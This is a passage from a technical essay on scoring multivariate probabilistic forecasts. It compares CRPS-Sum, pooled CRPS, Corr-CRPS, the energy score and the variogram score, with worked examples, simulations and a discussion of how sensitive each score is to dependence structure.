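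The second noise model beat GP-Copula on all three scores, so its result needs a different explanation. Repeating the latest value is a hard forecast to beat for exchange rates, and GP-Copula evidently did not beat it on this data. That is a problem with GP-Copula and the benchmark more than with CRPS-Sum. Both noise models add noise to each currency independently, so neither beat GP-Copula by having a better dependence structure.

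This dataset is also poorly suited to testing for dependence with CRPS-Sum. Salinas and colleagues noted that most of its predicted correlations are close to 1, because all the rates are relative to the US dollar. Getting such strong correlations slightly wrong barely changes a model's score. With eight variables, forecasting a correlation of 0.6 where the truth is 0.8 worsens the score by only 0.3%. The best score on exchange rates in the comparison by Hu and colleagues was 0.0046, barely below the noise models' scores from four years earlier, although the two evaluations may differ in their details.

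Koochali and colleagues advised avoiding CRPS-Sum where possible, and otherwise checking plain CRPS first. Checking CRPS first is sound advice but has limits. Correct marginals and a correct total together determine the correlation between two normal variables, but for other distributions or more variables they leave much of the dependence undetermined.

### Totals over the forecast horizon

The same method detects dependence across time if the evaluator adds up each path over the forecast horizon. For the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, starting from a known value, drawing the time steps independently raises the expected CRPS of the total by only 1.2% over the first two steps. Over 24 steps the increase is 14%, because the forecast underestimates the total's spread by more as the horizon gets longer. By then the forecast standard deviation is 4.7, while the true one is 12.7.

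Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Scan-Parallel Variational Inference for event-driven Latent Jump Models*, forecast the power use of 18 households for each of the next 30 minutes and use CRPS to score both the individual minutes and the total energy used. With 512 minutes of history, their model had a CRPS of 0.0630 kWh for total energy, against 0.0705 kWh for the better of two alternatives, an improvement of 11%. The improvement on the individual minutes was 9%.

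The similar margins show a limitation of scoring totals. The distribution of a total depends on both the marginals and the dependence, so a model with better forecasts for each minute will often forecast the total better too. The result supports using the model to forecast energy, but doesn't show that its paths have better dependence. Scoring the total again after shuffling each model's paths would help to separate the effect of the marginals from that of the dependence.

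Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FaCoDiff*, ran such a control for dependence between variables. They standardized the variables so that none dominated because of its units, then scored their sum. Next, they randomly re-paired the sampled trajectories of different variables, leaving each trajectory, and therefore each marginal forecast, unchanged. Re-pairing raised the CRPS of the sum by 24% on data from 137 solar stations and by 4% on 21 weather variables. The model's dependence structure therefore improved the forecast of the sum on both datasets, and much more so for solar power.

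### Averages and maxima over map areas

Weather forecasters apply the same idea to maps under the name pooled CRPS. For each path, the evaluator replaces the values in an area with their average or maximum, then computes the CRPS of the resulting numbers and repeats this for areas across the map. Google DeepMind evaluated its weather model FGN this way. Average pooling tests whether neighbouring places are warm or wet together, and maximum pooling tests the forecast of the strongest wind or heaviest rain anywhere in the area. Using areas of several sizes tests dependence over different distances.

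Pooling also reduces what meteorologists call the double penalty. If a forecast puts a rainstorm one grid cell too far east, a score for individual cells penalizes the error twice, once where the rain fell and once where the forecast put it. The average over an area that contains both cells is still right, but the pooled score no longer depends on where in the area the rain fell.

The averaging has to take place within each path. Pic and colleagues describe a related method by Stein and Stoop (2022), a neighbourhood CRPS that pools the forecasts and observations around each location. If an evaluator pools the values from all paths and locations into one set, the set no longer shows which values belonged to the same path. Shuffling the paths then leaves the score unchanged, so the score is again insensitive to dependence.

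### The correlation within a window

Hu and colleagues propose Corr-CRPS, which has a more direct target, the correlation between variables. For each pair of variables, they compute the correlation over the 24 or 30 time steps of the forecast window, both in each sample path and in the observed data. They then use CRPS to compare the observed correlation with the distribution of sampled correlations, and average the scores over all pairs and windows.

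Although they do not prove it, this score is proper by the transformation argument, because the correlation within a window is a number computed from the path. The correlation is undefined only if a series is constant throughout the window, and assigning a fixed value in such cases, for both samples and outcomes, keeps the score proper. The score is not strictly proper, since shifting a series or multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. A forecast can therefore have a perfect Corr-CRPS with the wrong level and spread.

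A short window makes the observed correlation noisy. For two unrelated series with 24 independent time steps, its standard deviation is about 0.21. If each series is an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, the standard deviation rises to roughly 0.4 because neighbouring values carry much of the same information. The score remains proper, since the true forecast's sample paths show the same variation, but the noise reduces its power to detect small errors in the correlation, so evaluators need many windows. The score also rewards the right spread of sampled correlations around the long-run value, so a forecaster should not concentrate them at that value.

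Shared patterns in the mean also make the score harder to interpret. Suppose two electricity series follow the same daily cycle, which accounts for 80% of each one's variance within the window, and their remaining errors are independent. The correlation within the window is then about 0.8. A model can reproduce this correlation by getting the daily cycle right, even if it has learned nothing about how the forecast errors depend on each other. The score is more informative about that dependence for data without a strong cycle, such as stock returns.

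In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, TSDiff had the best Corr-CRPS on both electricity and traffic, but its CRPS-Sum was about 2.5 times that of their own model. Both results can hold because the two scores measure very different things. The size of the reported Corr-CRPS values is harder to explain. A forecast that spreads its probability for a correlation evenly from −1 to 1 never has a CRPS above 0.67, yet ten of the eleven models scored more than 0.73 on stock returns. Either the reported values include some further scaling, or these models forecast the correlations worse than the even forecast would.

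## The energy score

CRPS-Sum scores one weighted sum of the variables, so it misses errors that appear only in other weighted sums. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced to extend CRPS to vectors, responds to errors in any weighted sum. Ziel and Berk call it probably the most widely used score for joint forecasts. Critics object that a forecast that ignores even a strong correlation often scores only a few percent worse.

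### Definition

For a joint forecast P and an outcome vector y, the energy score is

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are two independent paths from the forecast. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all time steps and variables. With a single component, the distance between X and y is |X − y|, and the formula is the one for CRPS.

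The score depends on the copula because the square root in the distance does not split into a separate term for each component. If the distance were the sum of the absolute differences instead, the score would be the summed CRPS. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, make the corresponding point about two-sample tests, where the test statistic splits into one piece per marginal if the distance uses absolute differences.

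A forecast distribution consisting of the paths (1, 2), (5, 6) and (9, 10) has an energy score of 3.14 when the outcome is (9, 10). Shuffling the second-step values to give (1, 10), (5, 2) and (9, 6) raises the score to 4.37, although the CRPS at each step stays the same.

### Why the energy score is strictly proper

If a forecaster announces P when outcomes Y follow Q, the expected penalty relative to the true forecast is

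E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖.

Twice this quantity is the energy distance between P and Q. It is zero only when P = Q, which can be shown using the weighted sums u₁Y₁ + … + u_dY_d whose squared weights add up to 1. Each set of weights is a direction in space. A vector's length is proportional to the average absolute value of its weighted sums over all directions, so the energy score is a constant (π/2 in two dimensions) times the average CRPS of these sums. The true distribution gives every sum its best expected CRPS. If the average gap in expected CRPS between the forecast and the true distribution is zero, the forecast therefore has the right distribution for every weighted sum, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem it has the right joint distribution.

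Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, credit Székely (2003) with showing that the energy score is strictly proper and Gneiting and Raftery with a more general proof. Both results cover a family of scores that raise the distances to a power β between 0 and 2, provided the averages are finite. Almost everyone uses β = 1, though smaller values suit data with very heavy tails. At β = 2 the score equals the squared distance between the forecast mean and the outcome, so it is no longer sensitive to spread or dependence.

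In the running example, the expected energy score is 0.843 for the true forecast and 0.868 for the independent one, a penalty of 2.9%. The penalty is small partly because the score averages over directions, combining the 23% penalty for the difference Y₁ − Y₂ with much smaller ones, such as 1.8% for the total. The difference also varies little when the correlation is 0.8, so its CRPS is small and contributes little to the average.

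### Estimating the score from sample paths

The energy score has no simple formula for most forecasts, so evaluators estimate it from M sample paths. The first term is the average distance from the M paths to the outcome. The second term uses distances between paths, and Ziel and Berk describe several ways to estimate it. The fastest pairs each path in one half of the ensemble with a path in the other, as for CRPS, and takes M/2 distances. A more precise version pairs each path with the next K paths. The most precise uses all M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 distances for 100 paths but 134 million for the 16,384 paths in some of their simulations. Each distance requires a sum over all d components. Sorting speeds up the all-pairs calculation for CRPS but does not work for vectors. Ziel and Berk recommend a small K for large ensembles and use K = 1 themselves.

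Many implementations average the distance over all M² ordered pairs of paths, including each path's zero distance to itself. This is correct if the ensemble itself is the forecast. If the ensemble is only a sample from an underlying distribution, this average understates the spread and raises the expected score of a good forecast by a fraction of about 1/M. That is 10% for 10 paths and 1% for 100, which is comparable to the penalty for wrong dependence. An evaluator who compares a 20-path model with a 100-path model this way may mostly be measuring ensemble size. Dividing the sum of distances by M(M − 1) instead of M² removes the bias.

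Computing time can be a constraint. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, describe a wind power problem with 645 components and a year of hourly forecasts. Estimating the average score took more than 12 hours on eight parallel cores, even with only 10 paths per forecast. Drawing the paths was part of the difficulty, because the computation needed to sample from a normal distribution with an unrestricted covariance matrix grows with the cube of the dimension.

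### Why the penalty is small

Suppose the true and forecast distributions are normal, with the same means and variances but different correlations. Σ is the true covariance matrix, Σ̂ is the forecast covariance matrix, and T is the sum of the variances.

Each term of the energy score is the average length of a normal vector Z with mean zero. Let W = ‖Z‖² be its squared length, with mean m. The mean of W is the sum of the variances of Z's components, so correlations do not affect it. They affect only how much W varies around m. Expanding the square root to second order gives

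E√W ≈ √m × (1 − Var(W) / (8m²)).

For a normal vector, Var(W) is twice the sum of the squared entries of its covariance matrix. The correlations affect the average distance only through this correction term.

The three differences X − Y, X − X′ and Y − Y′ have covariance matrices Σ + Σ̂, 2Σ̂ and 2Σ. All three have the same mean squared length, m = 2T, so the leading terms cancel in the expected penalty. What remains is ‖Σ − Σ̂‖² / (4(2T)^{3/2}), where ‖Σ − Σ̂‖² is the sum of squared differences between all entries of the two matrices. The score of the true forecast is about ½√(2T). Dividing one by the other gives

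relative penalty ≈ ‖Σ − Σ̂‖² / (8T²).

In the running example, the two off-diagonal entries each differ by 0.8, so the numerator is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28. The variances sum to 2, so the denominator is 32. The approximate penalty is therefore 4.0%, compared with an exact value of 2.9%. The table gives more comparisons, all for forecasts that treat the components as independent.

| True distribution, all variances 1 | Approximation | Exact |
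|---|---|---|
| Two components, correlation 1 | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| Two components, correlation 0.8 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 24 successive values of an AR(1) series, coefficient 0.8 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 168 successive values of the same series | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| Very many components, every pair correlated at 0.8 | 8.0% | 5.9% |

The approximation is rough for two components, where W varies a lot relative to its mean. If the two are weakly correlated, it is too large by a factor of about two. It is much more accurate with many components and short-range dependence.

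The formula also implies that a single high-variance variable can nearly eliminate the penalty. If the forecast in the running example also includes an unrelated third variable with variance 100, T rises from 2 to 102 and the approximate penalty falls from 4% to less than 0.002%. Rescaling all variables to unit variance before scoring raises the penalty to 1.8%.

### Many time steps and variables

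The range of the correlations determines whether the penalty shrinks as the forecast gets longer. With d components of variance 1, the denominator is 8d². If each component is correlated only with its near neighbours, the number of wrong entries in the covariance matrix grows in proportion to d, so the relative penalty shrinks roughly as 1/d. This is why the penalty for ignoring the dependence in the AR(1) series is 1.4% over a day of hourly values but only 0.25% over a week. If instead every pair has the same correlation ρ, as when all series share a common movement, the number of wrong entries grows as d², and the approximate penalty levels off at ρ²/8.

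Theoretical results on the energy distance are consistent with this for short-range dependence. In *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) prove that as the dimension grows, the leading part of the energy distance depends only on the two mean vectors and the two sums of variances. If a forecast has the right marginals, that part is zero. Zhu and Shao study tests that use the energy distance to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution, with the sample sizes fixed as the dimension grows. If the means and variances agree and the sum of squared covariance differences grows more slowly than the dimension, the tests reject no more often than their false-alarm rate. One of their simulations compares up to 500 independent coin flips with the same number of flips arranged in pairs, where each flip determines the other.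 With 70 and 30 samples, the tests lose much of their power.

Both results assume weak dependence, and neither rules out that more data would help. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, let the sample size grow with the dimension d. The test detects only differences in the means and the total variance if the sample size grows more slowly than √d, but it can also detect differences between the covariance matrices if the sample size grows faster. Their assumptions allow AR(1) dependence but exclude equal correlation between all pairs, the case where the formula predicts no fading.

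Unlike these tests, forecast evaluation scores both forecasts on the same outcomes, so much of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose 100 components form 50 separate pairs, each with a correlation of 0.8. Treating all the components as independent raises the expected energy score by only 0.08%. Because each pair provides separate evidence of the error, a few outcomes would be enough to detect it if both energy scores could be calculated exactly. With 100 sample paths per forecast, the noise from estimating the scores is far larger than the 0.08% difference, and detection takes roughly 2,500 cases at 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. For this kind of dependence, ensemble size limits detection more than the small difference in scores does.

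### Pinson and Tastu's experiment

Pinson and Tastu tested the energy score because, in applied work, better models of dependence seemed to improve it very little. They took a bivariate normal distribution as the truth and drew 1,000 outcomes from it. For each outcome they scored the true forecast and a wrong one, using 1,000 draws from each, and recorded the relative change in the average score. The wrong forecast had an error in its means, its variances or its correlation, but only one of these at a time.

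Errors in the means had by far the largest effect on the energy score, and errors in correlation had the smallest. In Pinson and Tastu's plots, the changes for the means were about 50 times as large as those for the variances. Forecasting independence when the true correlation was 1 worsened the score by about 7%. When the true correlation was 0.8, the score worsened by less than 4%, and forecasting 0.4 instead of 0.8 worsened it by less than 2%. The score also worsened more steeply when the forecast correlation was too high than when it was too low. Pinson and Tastu worried that this would discourage forecasters from moving away from independence.

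The factor of 50 depends heavily on the range of errors plotted. The errors in the mean went up to about 15 standard deviations, which no working forecast would show, whereas the error in a correlation is bounded. It is more informative to compare errors that receive the same penalty. In the running example, ignoring the correlation of 0.8 is penalized as much as a bias of 0.25 standard deviations in both means, or as making both standard deviations 37% too large. By this measure, the energy score is somewhat sensitive to dependence, but a fairly ordinary bias can outweigh an error in it.

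Pinson and Tastu then derived an exact formula for the relative penalty when a forecast has the right means and variances but assumes independence among n components that are perfectly correlated. The penalty is 7.4% for two components and rises with n, but stays below 15%. They present this as an upper bound on the score's ability to discriminate between dependence structures, and warn that realistic correlations would give a much smaller penalty.

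This bound holds for forecasts that ignore correlation, but not for every forecast that gets correlation wrong. If two quantities always move in opposite directions but the forecast has them always moving together, the penalty is 22%.

According to Pic and colleagues, Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) later confirmed this weakness in simulations of higher-dimensional normal vectors and proposed the variogram score as a remedy.

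### The Diebold–Mariano test

Ziel and Berk object to judging the energy score by relative changes and recommend the Diebold–Mariano test instead. Diebold and Mariano designed the test in 1995 for single-valued forecasts, but it works for any score.

The evaluator scores forecasts A and B on the same n outcomes and takes the difference Δᵢ = S(Aᵢ, yᵢ) − S(Bᵢ, yᵢ) for each. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

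DM = Δ̄ / se(Δ̄).

If the two forecasts have the same expected score, the statistic is approximately standard normal for large n. At the 5% level, a value above 1.645 is evidence that A is worse, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is evidence that the expected scores differ.

The standard error is s/√n only if the cases are independent, but forecast windows often overlap. Two 24-hour forecasts issued an hour apart share 23 hours of outcomes, so their score differences are correlated. The standard error must therefore include the covariances between nearby differences. If the differences follow an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.5, the variance of their average is three times as large as under independence, and a test statistic of 4 falls to 2.3. The test also assumes the expected difference is constant over the evaluation period.

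*Modeling Volatility and Dependence of European Carbon and Energy Prices* (2022) applies the test to energy scores in this way, with an adjustment that Harvey and colleagues published in 1997.

### Ziel and Berk's simulations

Ziel and Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with true correlations from −1 to 1, using 512 outcomes and 16,384 sample paths per forecast. They also found only small relative changes in the energy score. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%.

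The scores' test statistics were much closer together. When the true correlation was 0, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more for forecast correlations of at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal distributions especially well, reached 4 at 0.4 and −0.4, and the variogram score reached it at 0.6 and −0.5.

A forecast correlation of 0.4 when the true correlation is 0 raises the expected energy score by only 0.5%. Even so, a test statistic of 4 over 512 outcomes implies that about 200 independent outcomes would give 80% power. The percentages for the Dawid–Sebastiani score are large partly because its definition omits a constant from the normal log density. Restoring the constant would reduce the 175% figure to roughly 35% without changing the test statistic.

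Ziel and Berk's next experiment compares different kinds of error. The true distribution is bivariate normal with a correlation of 0.71. They chose six wrong forecasts that all have the same expected loss in log-likelihood. The table lists each forecast with its relative penalty in expected energy score.

| Error in the forecast | Energy score penalty |
|---|---|
| Both means shifted by 0.77 in the same direction | 27% |
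| Means shifted by 0.32 in opposite directions | 7% |
| Variances multiplied by 2.63 | 7% |
| Variances multiplied by 0.48 | 2.7% |
| Correlation 0 | 2.1% |
| Correlation 0.89 | 0.4% |

Even among equally unlikely forecasts, the energy score penalises a shared bias far more than a wrong correlation, so Pinson and Tastu's ordering doesn't depend only on which errors they plotted. But with 256 outcomes and 8,192 paths, the score detected all six errors, with average test statistics between about 3 and 8. The Dawid–Sebastiani score did better, with averages between about 5 and 9.

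Ziel and Berk also tested dependence that goes beyond correlation. Suppose someone in a household showers once every morning, at 6, 7 or 8, so electricity use always has exactly one peak. One wrong forecast gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak. Its marginals are right, but it gives about a 30% chance of no shower and about a 4% chance of three. Another wrong forecast is a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. With only 32 outcomes, the energy score's average statistic was at least about 4 for these two forecasts and for five others. The Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores each failed on some of them.

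These results needed very large ensembles. When Ziel and Berk varied the number of paths, 16 were far too few for most of the wrong forecasts. About 1,000 were enough for some, but for the two just described, even 16,384 may have been too few for the score to reach its full power. Going from three hours to nine lowered the statistics for nearly all the scores they tried.

### What the dispute settles

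Ziel and Berk are right on the narrow question of detection. A 0.5% change in the energy score can be highly significant, so it is a mistake to dismiss a 2% improvement as negligible without checking its standard error.

Pinson and Tastu are right about how the energy score weighs different errors, and a significance test does not change those weights. In the running example, a forecast with the correct correlation of 0.8 but both means 0.3 too high has an energy score penalty of 4.2%, so it ranks below the independent forecast, whose penalty is 2.9%. Yet an operator who relies on the biased forecast for the two-hour reserve would run short 2.5% of the time, against 11% with the independent one and an intended 5%. With enough data, the Diebold–Mariano test would show that the independent forecast has a significantly better expected energy score, even though the biased forecast is better for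 this operator.

Ziel and Berk's simulations mostly avoid this problem because they always compare a wrong forecast with the true one, whereas in practice every candidate is wrong in several ways. Their correlation experiments also used hundreds of independent outcomes, which standard benchmarks rarely have.

In a more realistic design, Alexander and colleagues fitted eight models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018, with eight series in each dataset. They then generated outcomes from each model in turn and checked how well the scores distinguished it from the others. Overall, a variogram score outperformed the energy score. Ziel and Berk's preference for the energy score therefore does not hold in every setting, but their advice to combine it with other scores still applies. They suggest CRPS for the marginals and a score of their own for the copulas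 of pairs of components.

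## The variogram score

The energy score averages over every weighted sum of the components, so an error that shows up mainly in the difference between two hours has little effect on it. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed a score that uses only differences between pairs of components. The idea comes from geostatistics, where a variogram describes how much measurements typically differ between two places a given distance apart. Quantities that move together stay close, so the typical size of their difference carries information about their dependence.

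### From one pair to a score

Let X be a path from the joint forecast P, and let y be the outcome. The variogram score of order p is

VS_p(P, y) = Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²,

with the sum over all pairs of components i and j. For each pair, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between the two observed values and raises it to the power p. The forecast's counterpart is the average of the same quantity over the sample paths. The evaluator squares the gap between the two numbers, multiplies it by the pair's weight w_ij and adds up the results. (Most definitions count each pair twice, once in each order. This doubles the score without affecting any comparison, and the numbers below count each pair once.)

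With p = 0.5, the earlier paths (1, 2), (5, 6) and (9, 10) score 0 for the outcome (9, 10), because the two values differ by 1 in every path and in the outcome. Shuffling the paths into (1, 10), (5, 2) and (9, 6) changes the differences to 9, 3 and 3. Their square roots average 2.15, and the score rises to (1 − 2.15)² = 1.33.

Stock (2022), in *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules*, gives a short proof that the score is proper. The forecast enters it only through one number per pair, m_ij = E|X_i − X_j|^p, and the best prediction of a random quantity under squared error is its mean. If t_ij is the true mean of |Y_i − Y_j|^p, the pair's expected penalty before weighting is

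Var(|Y_i − Y_j|^p) + (m_ij − t_ij)².

The forecast affects only the second term. That term is zero for the true distribution, but also for any other forecast with the right m_ij, so the score is not strictly proper.

### Choosing the power and the weights

A small p keeps rare large differences from dominating the score. Suppose two prices usually differ by 1 but one day differ by 9. A forecast difference of exactly 1 gets a penalty for that day of (3 − 1)² = 4 with p = 0.5, and (81 − 1)² = 6,400 with p = 2. The usual choice is 0.5, which is the default in the R packages scoringRules and scoringutils. The scoringutils manual page *variogram_score_multivariate* lists robustness to outliers as the advantage of low values. Alexander and colleagues point out that the score is most sensitive to changes in small differences when p = 0.5 and to changes in large ones when p = 2.

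The weights set how much each pair of components contributes to the score. Correlations are often strongest between neighbours, so evaluators may give distant pairs less weight. An example in scoringRules' *Multivariate Scoring Rules for Simulated Forecast Distributions* halves the weight with each additional step between two components. A weight of zero removes a pair, so an evaluator can score only neighbouring hours or only two particular variables.

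Equal weights, the default in both packages, can let pairs that differ in both variable and hour dominate the score. A forecast of 10 variables over 24 hours has 240 components and 28,680 pairs. Only 1,080 of these pairs (4%) link two variables at the same hour, and 2,760 (10%) link two hours of the same variable. The rest link different variables at different hours, such as one region's demand at 3 a.m. and another's at 5 p.m. Scoring the first two groups separately shows more clearly how well the forecast captures dependence between variables and over time. Variables with different units also need a common scale, because the difference between a temperature and a pressure otherwise depends on the units.

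### The running example

In the running example, Y₁ − Y₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2 − 2ρ. If σ is its standard deviation, the mean of √|Y₁ − Y₂| is 0.822√σ. This mean is 0.654 under the true distribution and 0.978 under the independent forecast. The true forecast's expected score is the variance of √|Y₁ − Y₂| under the true distribution, which is 0.077. The independent forecast's expected score is 0.077 + (0.978 − 0.654)² = 0.182.

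That is an increase of 136%, against 2.9% for the energy score, but the ratio of these increases doesn't measure how much better the variogram score detects the error, because the scores also differ in noise. Across cases, the difference between the two forecasts' variogram scores has a mean of 0.105 and a standard deviation of 0.180, so detecting the error takes about 18 independent cases at 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The CRPS of the difference Y₁ − Y₂ needs only about 12 cases, although it increases by only 23%.

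It is fairer to compare how heavily each score penalises ignoring the correlation relative to other mistakes. The energy score penalises it as much as making both standard deviations 37% too large, while the variogram score penalises it as much as making them 124% too large. The variogram score therefore gives dependence much more weight relative to errors in the spread.

The best power depends on whether the forecast misses a real correlation or includes one that does not exist. The table shows the penalty and the number of cases needed for each error when the correlation is 0.8.

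| Power p | True 0.8, forecast 0 | True 0, forecast 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 136%, 18 cases | 61%, 41 cases |
| 1 | 268%, 9 cases | 54%, 46 cases |
| 2 | 800%, 3 cases | 32%, 77 cases |

Three cases are too few for the normal approximation behind these numbers to be accurate. With p = 2, the score quickly detects a forecast of large differences when the real ones are small. When the real differences are large, squaring them adds so much noise that lower powers work better. Data with more extreme values than a normal distribution make this problem worse, so p = 0.5 is a cautious default, though it doesn't always give the most statistical power.

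### Errors the score misses or confuses

The variogram score depends only on differences between components, so a forecast that is 5 degrees too warm everywhere gets the same score as one without the bias. Stock confirmed this with two normal variables, 512 outcomes and 16,384 paths per forecast. Even when both means were wrong by up to two standard deviations, almost none of the Diebold–Mariano statistics were significant. Pic and colleagues argue that a known limitation of this kind helps make a score interpretable.

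The shared amount can also be random. If a forecaster draws a random number for each path and adds it to all of that path's components, the total becomes more uncertain but the score stays the same. With two variables, the variogram score depends only on their difference, while CRPS-Sum depends only on their total.

A bad score does not prove that the correlation is wrong, because the size of a difference also depends on the means and variances. For p = 2 the expected value has a simple formula:

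E|X₁ − X₂|² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Other powers combine the same quantities in a less obvious way. The next table uses p = 0.5 to score four normal forecasts for the running example, all with the correct means.

| Forecast | Standard deviation of each variable | Correlation | Variance of the difference | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.077 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.182 |
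| Too wide | 2.24 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.182 |
| Independent and too narrow | 0.45 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.077 |

The too-wide forecast has exactly the right correlation but gets the same score as the independent forecast on every outcome. The last forecast is wrong about both the correlation and the spread, yet it gets the same score as the true distribution. An operator who used it to set the reserve for the two-hour total would run short 29% of the time instead of 5%. Its CRPS would be about 10% worse for each variable, so Scheuerer and Hamill advise evaluating the marginals separately before the joint distribution. For two normal variables, this added check is enough to detect a wrong correlation, since correct marginals and the right average difference leave only one possible correlation.

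Negative correlations are harder to detect. If the true correlation is −0.8, the independent forecast's penalty is only 10%, and detection takes about 240 cases instead of 18. Stock found the same asymmetry with p = 1. At a true correlation of −0.8, 512 outcomes were not enough to reject forecasts with correlations of −0.9, −0.7 or −0.6. The score did much better when the true correlation was positive.

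The score also loses most of its sensitivity when two components have very different levels, such as demand at night and demand in the early evening. If one value always exceeds the other, the average absolute difference equals the difference between the two means, so the correlation has no effect with p = 1 and only a small effect with p = 0.5. If Y₂ in the running example has a mean of 10 instead of 0, and the forecast has the correct mean, detecting the missing correlation takes about 6,000 cases. Subtracting a fixed daily profile from the outcomes and the sample paths before scoring restores most of the lost power, and the score remains proper as long as the profile is the same for every forecast.

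Finally, the score uses only averages, and only for pairs. In the running example, a forecast in which the two hours always differ by the same amount, about 0.43, ties with the truth, because the square root of that difference matches the true average of about 0.654. Such a forecast would be useless for planning how fast a plant may have to ramp up. The score can also entirely miss dependence among three components. Suppose a machine either runs or stands idle in each of three hours, with equal probability, and always runs in an even number of them. Any two of the hours are independent, so a forecast that treats all three as independent has the right average for every pair.

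### Scheuerer and Hamill's simulations

Scheuerer and Hamill simulated forecasts with wrong means, variances or correlations and found their score "distinctly more discriminative" than existing ones when the correlations were wrong. Stock later repeated the experiments and added Diebold–Mariano tests. The outcomes came from a normal distribution with 5 or 15 components, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between components i and j was exp(−|i − j|/r). The true r was 3, which gives neighbouring components a correlation of 0.72. One wrong forecast used r = 2 (0.61 for neighbours) and another used r = 4.5 (0.80). Each run had 5,000 outcomes and ensembles of 20 or 100 paths, and Stock repeated each run ten times to see whether the average scores of different forecasts overlapped.

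The variogram score separated the true forecast from both wrong ones at p = 0.5 and p = 1, even with 20 paths. The usual energy score did not separate them with either ensemble size, and its test statistics were often insignificant. At p = 2 the variogram score was noisier but still did better than the usual energy score. Going from 5 components to 15 made the variogram score slightly worse, although the number of pairs rose from 10 to 105.

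In Stock's two-variable experiment, by contrast, the energy score was good at detecting wrong correlations. With its distances raised to the power 0.5, it even beat the variogram score with p = 1. But each forecast in that experiment had 16,384 paths. With 20 or 100 paths, estimation noise hides much of the small difference in energy scores, so the variogram score's advantage is largest for the ensemble sizes that forecasters use in practice.

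Small ensembles also bias the variogram score. Estimating m_ij from M paths introduces random error, which raises a pair's expected penalty by the forecast variance of |X_i − X_j|^p divided by M. This extra penalty is smaller for forecasts whose components stay closer together, so it favours correlations that are too strong. For neighbouring components in Stock's design, with 20 paths, this bias cancels about a fifth of the penalty for the r = 4.5 forecast at p = 0.5, and more than half at p = 2. Consistent with this, Stock found weaker evidence against that forecast at higher powers, especially with the small ensemble. Subtracting the sample variance divided by M from each squared gap removes the bias.

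Among errors in the marginals, the variogram score with p = 0.5 was worse than the energy score at detecting a false trend in the means, but better at detecting variances that were 50% too large or a third too small. The documentation page *Variogram Score*, for a Python library, describes the score as less sensitive to marginal performance than the energy score, which is true for errors in the means but not in the variances.

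Scheuerer and Hamill used wind speed forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado and reached the same conclusion about correlations. They also simulated counts from a Poisson distribution. Alexander and colleagues report that every score except the variogram score with p = 0.5 had problems ranking the forecasts correctly in that simulation.

### Models fitted to financial data

Alexander and colleagues tested the scores on eight financial models that differ in their marginals, their dependence structure and whether they use 250 or 2,000 days of past data. At the start of each quarter, they refitted the models and took each in turn as the truth. They drew 5,000 outcomes for the next day from that model and scored all eight models on them. They did this for 50 dates with exchange rates, 66 with interest rates and 82 with commodities.

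They used three measures. The mean relative score is the average ratio of one model's score to the true model's. The error rate is the share of individual outcomes on which a wrong model scores better than the true one. The discrimination heuristic divides each model's average score by the true model's average score, then averages these ratios over all eight models. Across all datasets, the heuristic averaged 1.23 for the energy score, 2.79 for the variogram score with p = 0.5, 5.30 with p = 1 and 78.13 with p = 2.

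The highest error rate also came from p = 2, even though it looks far better by this measure. The next table gives error rates when the true model is DCC-GARCH, in which both volatility and correlations change over time. The ranges cover the three datasets. The last column compares DCC-GARCH only with CCC-GARCH, which uses the same type of marginals but keeps the correlations constant.

| Score | All seven wrong models | Constant-correlation model only |
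|---|---|---|
| Variogram, p = 0.5 | 31–32% | 39–45% |
| Variogram, p = 1 | 39–41% | 42–46% |
| Variogram, p = 2 | 50–54% | 45–47% |
| Energy | 40–42% | 41–47% |

With p = 2, the wrong model scores better on about half of the days. The true model still has the better average in most settings because the wrong model receives enormous penalties on a few days, but an average that depends on so few days is unreliable in a small sample. When Alexander and colleagues used 100 outcomes instead of 5,000, the score with p = 2 sometimes ranked every wrong model they plotted above the true one. The energy score produced fewer ranking errors, and the variogram scores with p = 0.5 and p = 1 mainly failed to distinguish the true model from the related model with constant correlation.

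They conclude that p = 0.5 is the best choice in most settings, but this result is weaker evidence about dependence than it appears. When the wrong model differs mainly in its correlations, the variogram score's error rate with p = 0.5 is only about two percentage points below the energy score's in each dataset. Most of the variogram score's overall advantage comes from two models whose forecasts are much sharper than the others. On exchange rates, these two models scored better than the true model on 16% and 18% of the outcomes under the variogram score, and on 41% and 42% under the energy score. The experiment mostly shows that the variogram score is good at detecting forecasts with too little spread, as Stock's simulations also suggest.

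### Disagreement with the energy score as a diagnostic

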